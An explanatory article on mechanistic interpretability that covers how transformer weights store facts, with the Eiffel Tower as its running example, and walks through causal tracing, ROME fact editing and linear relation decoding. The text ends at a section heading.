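# How large language models store knowledge, and why people cannot read it without context

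## What weights are and what it would mean to read them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in some words, computes a probability for each possible next word, and picks one. A chatbot repeats this step until the reply is complete. Engineers write this short procedure by hand, but not the numbers it uses, which are called weights (or parameters). The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next word of some training text, and a separate algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the right word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that training repeats this process trillions of times, and that a large model has billions or even trillions of weights.

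The weights stay fixed after training. If the model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" without a search engine, the weights must contain whatever makes that possible. Anyone with the file can print all the weights, but a person would learn almost nothing from the printout. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. The gap comes partly from how the weights work together and partly from what the person looking at them lacks.

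### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a design from 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, is a useful example because it is tiny by today's standards, with few enough parts to count. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) list it at 124.4 million weights in *Interfaces and Modules*.

Text enters the model as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A table of weights, the embedding, supplies a vector for each token, in this model an ordered list of 768 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Twelve blocks follow, and each has an attention layer and then an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes a block as two additions:

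$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Earlier content stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last block, another table, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities.

Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Each layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 Small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks a head's work into steps. The head multiplies the residual vector at every position by a weight matrix $W_V$, which gives a short vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 Small). It mixes these short vectors across positions, in proportions that it computes for each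 prompt with two more matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Then it multiplies the mixture by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. Information about "Tower" can therefore reach the position of "in", where the model predicts the next token.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. In GPT-2 Small it has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the 768 entries of the vector by its 768 incoming weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The simplest function in common use, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer multiplies the function's output, called the neuron's activation, by the neuron's 768 outgoing weights and adds the products to the residual stream. This gives one MLP layer about 4.7 million weights. The attention layer beside it has 2.4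 million, so the MLP layers hold two thirds of the weights in the blocks.

Elhage and colleagues also describe the smallest model of this family, which has no blocks, only the embedding $W_E$ and the unembedding $W_U$. At best, it can predict each token from the one before it, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Even in this model, the association is hard to locate. To score "Obama", the model multiplies the vector for "Barack" in $W_E$, entry by entry, with the vector for "Obama" in $W_U$ and sums the products. At GPT-2's width that sum has 768 terms, and no single term contains the association.

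Neurons and heads are parts of the architecture, while a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and heads as coordinates and features as hypotheses about the variables that a model uses. Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in activation space, which is also how *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines "feature". A direction is a fixed list of numbers $v$ with as many entries as the residual vector $r$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives $v \cdot r$, which is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A model can have more such directions than neurons if the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

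### What a prompt does

A model's weights are stored on a disk, but its activations, the temporary numbers it computes between input and output, do not exist until it receives a prompt. For a ten-token prompt, GPT-2 Small computes 368,640 neuron activations (3,072 neurons in each of twelve layers, at ten positions), in addition to the residual vectors and the outputs of the attention heads. A different prompt produces different activations from the same weights.

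Researchers can read two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. The weights always contain whatever the model has learned about the Eiffel Tower, mixed in with everything else. Activations related to the tower appear only when an input involves it, and they last only for that run. Researchers can record both sets completely, which Quanta Magazine notes is more than any neuroscientist can do for a brain, but the numbers alone do not explain how the model works. Researchers can also edit a weight, which affects every later prompt, or an activation, which affects only one run. To see what part of the activations does, they can copy it from one prompt into the processing of another and observe how the output changes.

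### Why a single weight has no meaning alone

A network with two neurons is enough to show why weights are hard to read. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \; - \; 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

For the inputs 1 and 0, the neurons give 1 and 0, so $y = 1$. For 1 and 1, the neurons give 2 and 1, so $y = 2 - 2 = 0$. Here are the network's weights, followed by two altered versions.

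| Version | First neuron: incoming / bias / outgoing | Second neuron: incoming / bias / outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 / 0 / 1 | 1, 1 / −1 / −2 |
| Neurons swapped | 1, 1 / −1 / −2 | 1, 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Second neuron rescaled | 1, 1 / 0 / 1 | 2, 2 / −2 / −1 |

All three compute the same $y$ for every input. The swap changes nothing because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The rescaling changes nothing because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, and halving the outgoing weight cancels that. Any positive factor would work. With 1,000 in place of 2, the outgoing −2 becomes −0.002. A large number in the file therefore shows only which of many equivalent versions this is, not that the number is important.

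*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) uses the term symmetry for such a change, which alters the weights but not the network's function. One function therefore corresponds to a whole class of weight settings (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*). The class is large because a layer of $n$ neurons can be ordered in $n!$ ways (that is, $n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$), which makes 2 for two neurons, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten. For the 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, $n!$ has 9,382 digits, and each of the model's twelve layers can be reordered independently.

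The rescaling trick does not work on GPT-2, which uses a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU. Kozyra and Bronstein point out that GELU lacks this symmetry, but they find others in the attention heads. The mixing proportions depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so one can multiply $W_K$ by any invertible matrix and undo it in $W_Q$. The same goes for $W_V$ and $W_O$. Some weights have no effect at all. A bias in the computation of the keys (the vectors that $W_K$ produces) shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount, and the step that turns scores into proportions is unaffected by such a shift. Replacing all 9,216 of these biases in GPT-2 Small with random numbers would leave the output the same, apart from rounding.

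The residual stream has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that, leaving normalization steps aside, the model would behave the same if the stream were rotated and every matrix that interacts with it were rotated to match. The 300th entry of the vector therefore has no fixed meaning, which is one reason researchers look for directions instead of entries.

A reader with the whole file loses nothing when someone shuffles the neurons, however many orderings are possible, because each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. But the symmetries do prevent a reader from interpreting a weight by its position or size, or comparing two separately trained models number by number. Methods for merging such models have to match up the neurons first. A reader can hope to find meaning in combinations that the symmetries preserve, such as the product $W_O W_V$, or a neuron's incoming weights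 taken together with its outgoing ones.

Activations are hard to interpret for some of the same reasons. If the little network had a third neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with an outgoing weight of zero, anyone recording activations would find a neuron that detects when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, even though the network doesn't use it. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built such cases systematically by adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons. They measured how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs. These patterns of similarity could be almost unrelated in two networks that compute exactly the same function, and closely matched in networks that compute different functions. Their theory, which covers networks with one hidden layer, also shows that under certain conditions,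 all the networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible weights have the same pattern.

### What it can mean for a model to know something

In the same work, Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks on exclusive or from random starting points and got six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that compute different functions. The formula $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ also gives the right answer on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but at the inputs 2 and 0 it gives 2, while the formula above gives 0. If knowing exclusive or means answering correctly, both networks know it, and the difference between them does not matter.

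In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) treats answering correctly as the weakest sense of "know". Following Martin Davies (1990), she says that a system that merely answers correctly conforms to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", and we can't tell from its answers on ordinary pictures which rule describes it. She also describes an image classifier that recognized horses very reliably, but researchers then noticed that the horse pictures in its data all had a watermark.

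A stronger claim is that the model has an internal state that causes the answer. Unless the state is specified, this is trivial, because every output of a program has some internal cause. The claim becomes informative when an experimenter can alter a particular state and see the answer about the Eiffel Tower change while answers about other things stay the same.

Budding requires more than that. Suppose a network answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts about sights in those cities. It might have a separate mechanism for every sentence in its training data, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Each mechanism would cause its answer, but editing one would leave the others unchanged. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense requires what he calls causal systematicity, which means that one common factor inside the network mediates all the prompts about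 the Eiffel Tower and another mediates all those about the Brandenburg Gate. The inputs and outputs must also have meanings that someone can describe, and prompts with the same meaning must share a property that sends them down the same path. Explicit knowledge is stronger still. An old-fashioned expert system has it, because a programmer can look up the rule "Paris is the capital of France" in its database.

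Davies thought that neural networks would fail the condition about a shared property. Such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee", so there is no identical pattern for later processing to use. Budding weakens the condition to require only that similar inputs have nearby vectors, which embeddings provide. She relies on experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues as evidence that the result is causally systematic. They edited single facts in a language model and found that its answers to most paraphrased prompts matched the edit. She calls this evidence preliminary, since the answers to some paraphrases did not match and some unrelated answers changed. Her weaker condition also makes tacit knowledge a matter of degree, because nearness is, and there is no agreed number of paraphrases for which the answers have to match. She does not dwell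 on this problem. Some philosophers would object to the word "knowledge" altogether, because a model may lack the concept of a capital or of France, but she sets that dispute aside.

From here on, "the model knows X" means that the model has an internal state that causes its right answer about X and that an experimenter could in principle find and change. Correct answers are evidence for such a state. Tacit knowledge in Budding's sense requires further evidence that the same state causes the right answer across many phrasings. A model that can recite a poem but do nothing else with it knows the poem only in the first sense.

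### Information that a reader can use

Suppose a model does know where the Eiffel Tower is. Then the weights contain that information, and a person with the printout still cannot get at it. In the standard theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, there is no room for this complaint, because Shannon's measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed that assumption. They let $\mathcal{V}$ stand for the set of prediction methods that a given reader is able to use, and asked how much some data $X$ helps that reader to predict something of interest, $Y$:

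$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the reader's uncertainty about $Y$ without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. Each is the lowest average surprise that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, where surprise is $-\log$ of the probability the method gave to the true value of $Y$. Usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the reader's uncertainty. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

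Their main example is an encrypted message. The message is either "attack" or "wait", with equal probability, and the sender adds random padding and encrypts it with RSA, a common method whose encryption key is public. A reader who holds the private key can decrypt the text and learn the word, so the text gives that reader one bit of usable information. A reader with an ordinary computer and no private key can still only guess, and gets practically zero bits. Shannon's measure gives one bit in both cases, because the encrypted text is the same and unlimited computation would break the code. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create information by Shannon's measure. Decryption adds nothing to the message in Shannon's sense, but it makes the text more useful to a human reader.

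This measure requires someone to choose $Y$ in advance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, drop that requirement and ask how much structure of any kind a reader with limited computing time can find. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, they choose the one with the smallest total of its own length and the bits still needed to specify the data with its help. The program's length, which they call epiplexity, is the amount of structure the reader can extract, and the remaining bits are what looks random to that reader. Their clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small secret seed into a long string of digits. The string has only as much Shannon entropy as the seed. But nearly every bit is noise to a reader who lacks the seed and has only a practical amount of computation, and Finzi and colleagues prove that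 such a reader can find almost no structure in the string. They also warn that the size of a weight file can greatly overestimate the information in it, especially when a big model has had little training data.

Weights resemble the encrypted message in that a reader with the right context can get a great deal out of them. The most important context is public: the architecture, the table of tokens and a prompt. Running the model corresponds to decryption. But while cryptographers design a code so that nothing usable remains without the key, nobody designed weights to hide anything, and partial readings may well be possible. The term "usable information" also applies only loosely to one particular model, because Xu and colleagues define their measure for quantities that vary. Applying it strictly would require a population of models that place the Eiffel Tower in different cities, with $X$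 as the weight file and $Y$ as the city.

A person could, in principle, do GPT-2 Small's calculations by hand. Finzi and colleagues use the standard estimate of two arithmetic operations per weight for each token processed, which comes to about 249 million operations per token for this model. At one operation per second, without breaks, the first token of the prompt would take nearly eight years. After working through the whole prompt, the person would have a predicted next word, perhaps "Paris", but would still not know which of the 124 million weights had mattered.

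## One fact about a landmark: how it is stored and recalled

Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Researchers split such a fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (being in a city) and an object (Paris). Most of what they know about how a model gets from subject to object comes from two older models with public weights, GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (28 layers and 6 billion weights). They can trace how the fact moves through these models fairly well, but they have had much less success in understanding the weights it comes from.

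### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the incoming weights of a neuron in an MLP layer its key, $k_i$, and the outgoing weights its value, $v_i$. Leaving out the biases, the layer's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is the simple function that each neuron applies. The better the vector $x$ matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the residual stream. So far this only renames the arithmetic, and even a layer with random weights fits the description. To count as a memory in any interesting sense, the keys of a trained model should respond to recognizable things, and the values should favor sensible next words.

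Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked ten neurons per layer at random and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The students saw only the strongest examples, so the patterns may not describe what a neuron does when it is weakly active.

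The values were harder to read. The researchers multiplied each one by the unembedding to rank possible next tokens, then compared the top token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but leaves most values unexplained. In the lower ten layers, they almost never matched.

A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in it. A layer may well work as a memory, but its output is usually a blend of hundreds of values, so it is unlikely to have one neuron for the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" as its value.

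### Three steps from the tower to Paris

The model makes its prediction at "of", several positions after the tower's name, so attention heads have to carry information from the name to that position. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what information moves and at which layers. They took about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, and stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions in a window of neighboring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J).

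When they blocked information from the subject from reaching the last position in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. Blocking information from the other words, such as "is in the city of", at earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore receives the relation before it receives the information it needs about the subject.

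Meanwhile, the MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name, "Tower" in our prompt. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to this vector partway through the model and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose layer by layer to almost half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Setting the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero across ten early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

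In models of this kind, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "Tower" cannot depend on the question that follows. The model therefore assembles facts about the tower before it processes the question that determines which fact is needed.

Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top token was the model's final answer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. At extraction, the right answer ranked, on average, about 1,000th among the tokens in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not just passing on the subject's most prominent attribute.

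Some of the heads also contain facts themselves, in addition to transporting facts from the MLP layers. The product of a head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices determines what it writes when it attends to a given token. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, at least one head's product placed the right answer among its top ten outputs for a token of the subject's name.

The steps are also less orderly than they sound. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as one asking which country the Colosseum is in, and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. The right answer scores highest because more than one mechanism raises its score. A head that extracts the same kind of attribute whatever the question can therefore still be useful.

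### Causal tracing

The blocking experiments follow information on its way to the last position. Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced, looks for the activations that are enough to bring the answer back after an experimenter has damaged the input. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all the activations.
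2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model no longer has a clear signal about which landmark is meant, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but at one position and layer the experimenter puts back the saved clean activation. Everything after that point runs as usual.

The indirect effect of that activation is the amount of probability it restores:

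$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

In an example from a later study by Peter Hase and colleagues, corrupting the input with noise reduced GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 residual vector at the last subject token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring late layers at the last position also had strong effects, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from that position.

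The researchers then tested whether the MLP layers were needed. They restored an early vector at the subject but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead caused no comparable loss. They hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the model receive a vector identifying the subject and add stored properties to it.

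### Editing the fact

If that is right, it should be possible to change the fact by changing one of those layers. Meng and colleagues did this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It alters only $W$, the matrix of outgoing weights in one MLP layer, and treats that whole matrix as a memory. Unlike Geva and colleagues, they use "key" to mean $k$, the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the last subject token. The value is the matrix's output for that key, $Wk$.

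To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the method uses a key $k_*$ for the tower and a new value $v_*$. It computes the key by running the model on the tower's name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and averaging the activations. To find the value, an optimizer adjusts a vector until the model answers "Berlin" when that vector replaces the layer's output. A penalty discourages large changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a". The procedure doesn't require anyone to read the old value or know what the numbers in the new one mean.

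The edited matrix is then

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value we want and the value the layer gives now. $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over many other keys, collected from Wikipedia text, and is included to keep the edit away from directions that other subjects use.

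Two-dimensional vectors are enough to see it work. Let the first entry of a value stand for "Paris" and the second for "Berlin". The Eiffel Tower has the key $(1, 0)$ and the Brandenburg Gate has $(1, 1)$, so the keys overlap. This matrix gets both facts right:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

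If the sample contains each key once, then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new value is $(0, 1)$ and the old one is $(1, 0)$, so the difference is $(-1, 1)$. The denominator is $1 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 0 = 1$, which leaves $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$. The edit is

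$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the tower's key gives $(0, 1)$, Berlin. The gate's key still gives $(0, 1)$, because its product with $(1, -1)$ is zero. But a third landmark that was not in the sample, with the key $(1, 0.5)$, gave $(0.5, 0.5)$ before the edit and now gives $(0, 1)$, so the edit has changed its output to Berlin too. A real model has far more subjects than dimensions, so some disturbance of this kind is unavoidable, and $C$ only keeps it small on average.

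Our edit of one fact was a rank-one update, which generally changes nearly every number in the matrix a little. In GPT-2 XL, that matrix has 10.2 million entries.

Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false fact. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one. For neighboring subjects, which share the old object and should keep it, they counted a success if the old object was more probable than the new one.

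| | Edited prompt: new object wins | Paraphrases: new object wins | Neighbors: old object wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary training adds the new fact but damages facts about similar subjects, while ROME largely leaves them intact. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, a detail that was not part of the edit. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

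But the edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. ROME changes how the model completes prompts that start with the tower's name, but it doesn't guarantee a change for prompts that start with the city. This limit is related to the "reversal curse" seen in training. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin would also stop naming it as a sight in Paris, so the edit is closer to changing an association than a belief about the world.

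### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

A successful edit does not by itself prove that tracing found where the fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this connection fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to overwrite it at nine different layers. If editing works because it changes the fact where it is stored, it should work best for the facts that tracing places in the edited layer.

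A stronger tracing effect did not make a fact easier to edit. At layer 6, the method's usual choice for GPT-J, facts with stronger effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

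ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was arguably little variance left to explain. But this is also a problem for the idea that a fact has a particular location. If an edit succeeds at both layer 5 and layer 17, its success at either layer doesn't show where the original fact was.

The likely explanation is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Any layer that writes to the "Tower" position before the attention heads read from it can add a signal for "Berlin" strong enough to outweigh the old signal for "Paris", which may still be there. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which fits this result better than the idea that each fact is stored in one place.

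Hase and colleagues also looked for an editing task on which tracing would be informative. They found one by making the task resemble tracing. They corrupted the subject and trained a layer to restore the correct answer. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one. These results don't show that causal tracing is wrong about activations. It measures the effect of restoring an activation on a particular prompt, not which weights to change.

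### Trying to read the lookup

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how the weights of MLP layers build up the subject's vector. They studied facts about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, using Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. To complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has to combine the tokens for "Michael" and "Jordan", because many other people have one of those names.

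The researchers first removed everything the task did not need. In the simplified version, the two earliest attention layers bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and five MLP layers of about 10,000 neurons each process the combination. A linear probe (a weighted sum for each sport, with weights fitted to examples) can then read the sport from the resulting vector. This version got the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

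The simplest hypothesis was that certain neurons detect a full name, responding to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either alone, and write the sport directly. The researchers compared each neuron's activation for the real athlete's name with its activation for mixed names such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith". The neurons that write the sport responded specially to the full name, but much of this response was already present in their input from earlier neurons, so the names were combined over several steps.

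They next hypothesized that the early layers scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, as a hash function does, and that later layers look up the sport for each scrambled name. If so, a probe should not be able to read the sport before the lookup. But the probe's accuracy rose steadily through the layers where the scrambling was supposed to happen. This ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis, and they could neither prove nor rule out a looser one. After six or seven months of full-time work, they gave up on a neuron-by-neuron explanation.

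The researchers suggest that the lookup may have no readable intermediate steps because the facts are arbitrary. Nothing about the name Tim Duncan implies basketball, and knowing his sport does not help with George Brett's. Learning a rule, such as how to add numbers, requires a model to compute intermediate results that a person might recognize, but memorizing arbitrary pairs does not, so any arrangement of weights that returns the right sport is good enough. The researchers also trained small networks to memorize random labels for pairs of integers, and these networks were no easier to understand. Still, they studied only 1,500 facts, in layers with about 50,000 neurons that also do many other jobs, and they did not claim to have shown that the lookup is unreadable in principle.

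Efficient storage makes the problem worse. Identifying one city out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, but a neuron reserved for that fact in GPT-2 XL would use 3,200 weights. Pressure to store many facts should therefore favor spreading them over shared neurons. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) defines a set of facts as a table that assigns a value to each key, and studies the smallest number of weights an MLP needs to be able to store any such table.

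*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows that the number of facts an MLP can hold grows with its size at the best rate that information theory allows. Its explanation builds on an old kind of memory, called Hebbian, in which one stores a pair by adding the product of value and key to a matrix:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

With the keys from the earlier example, this matrix returns $(1, 1)$ for the Eiffel Tower, a tie between Paris and Berlin, because the tower's key overlaps with the gate's. Transforming the keys first fixes this. Two neurons that compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ turn $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which do not overlap. The Hebbian sum then returns the right city for each landmark. A linear step would also work for two keys, but when there are more keys than dimensions, only a nonlinear step can make them all independent.

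An MLP holds fewer facts if the keys or values cluster together, and a whole transformer block reaches the best rate only if the noise that attention adds to the keys stays within bounds. The result describes how much a layer can hold but gives no procedure for reading a trained one. The same paper says that fact-storing MLPs "remain poorly understood".

### Reading the answer with a linear map

Nanda and colleagues suggest leaving the lookup closed and studying the vector it produces, and here the results are much better. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether everything the model does between the subject's vector $s$ and its answer could be replaced, for one relation $r$, by a single formula:

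$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

They obtained $W_r$ from the model itself. For eight example subjects, they calculated how much a tiny change in each entry of $s$ changes each entry of the final vector, then averaged the results. They calculated the list $b_r$ from the same examples. The constant $\beta$ corrects for changes that would otherwise be too small. A good formula should also work on other subjects.

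Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. It failed badly on others. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The relations that did worst had names of people or companies as answers, and the researchers suspect that there are too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer.

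Where the formula works, it can also be run backwards to calculate the change to Miles Davis's vector that should turn his instrument from trumpet to guitar. Inserting the changed vector into the model often has that effect, so the model does use the information the formula captures.

The formula can recover a fact that the model does not state. The researchers wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then ask GPT-J to complete the same sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time. The formula for the relation, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

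A linear formula can look accurate simply because the full model tends to give one default answer for a relation and the formula always returns that answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) points out this problem and uses a different measure of linear fit, on 28 relations in newer models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Within each model, the relations that fit well by the new measure mostly also did well on the older test (correlations between 0.86 and 0.90). Linear decoding therefore seems to be a real property of some relations, and how well it works still varies between relations in newer models.

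### Two facts in a row

Some questions require two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The model answered "Austin". It might have first retrieved Texas and then its capital, or it might have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

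To see the steps, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. People labeled the relevant features by looking at text that activates them. A graph of how these features influence one another showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favor "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating alongside this path.

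Since the graph describes the imitation, the researchers tested its account on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the direct link, this swap should have had no effect.

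However, a model may not always use the intermediate fact. Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* that models often fail to recall the facts a reasoning question needs and take shortcuts instead. Artificially strengthening this recall improved the models' answers. Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example because it worked, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

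### Newer models

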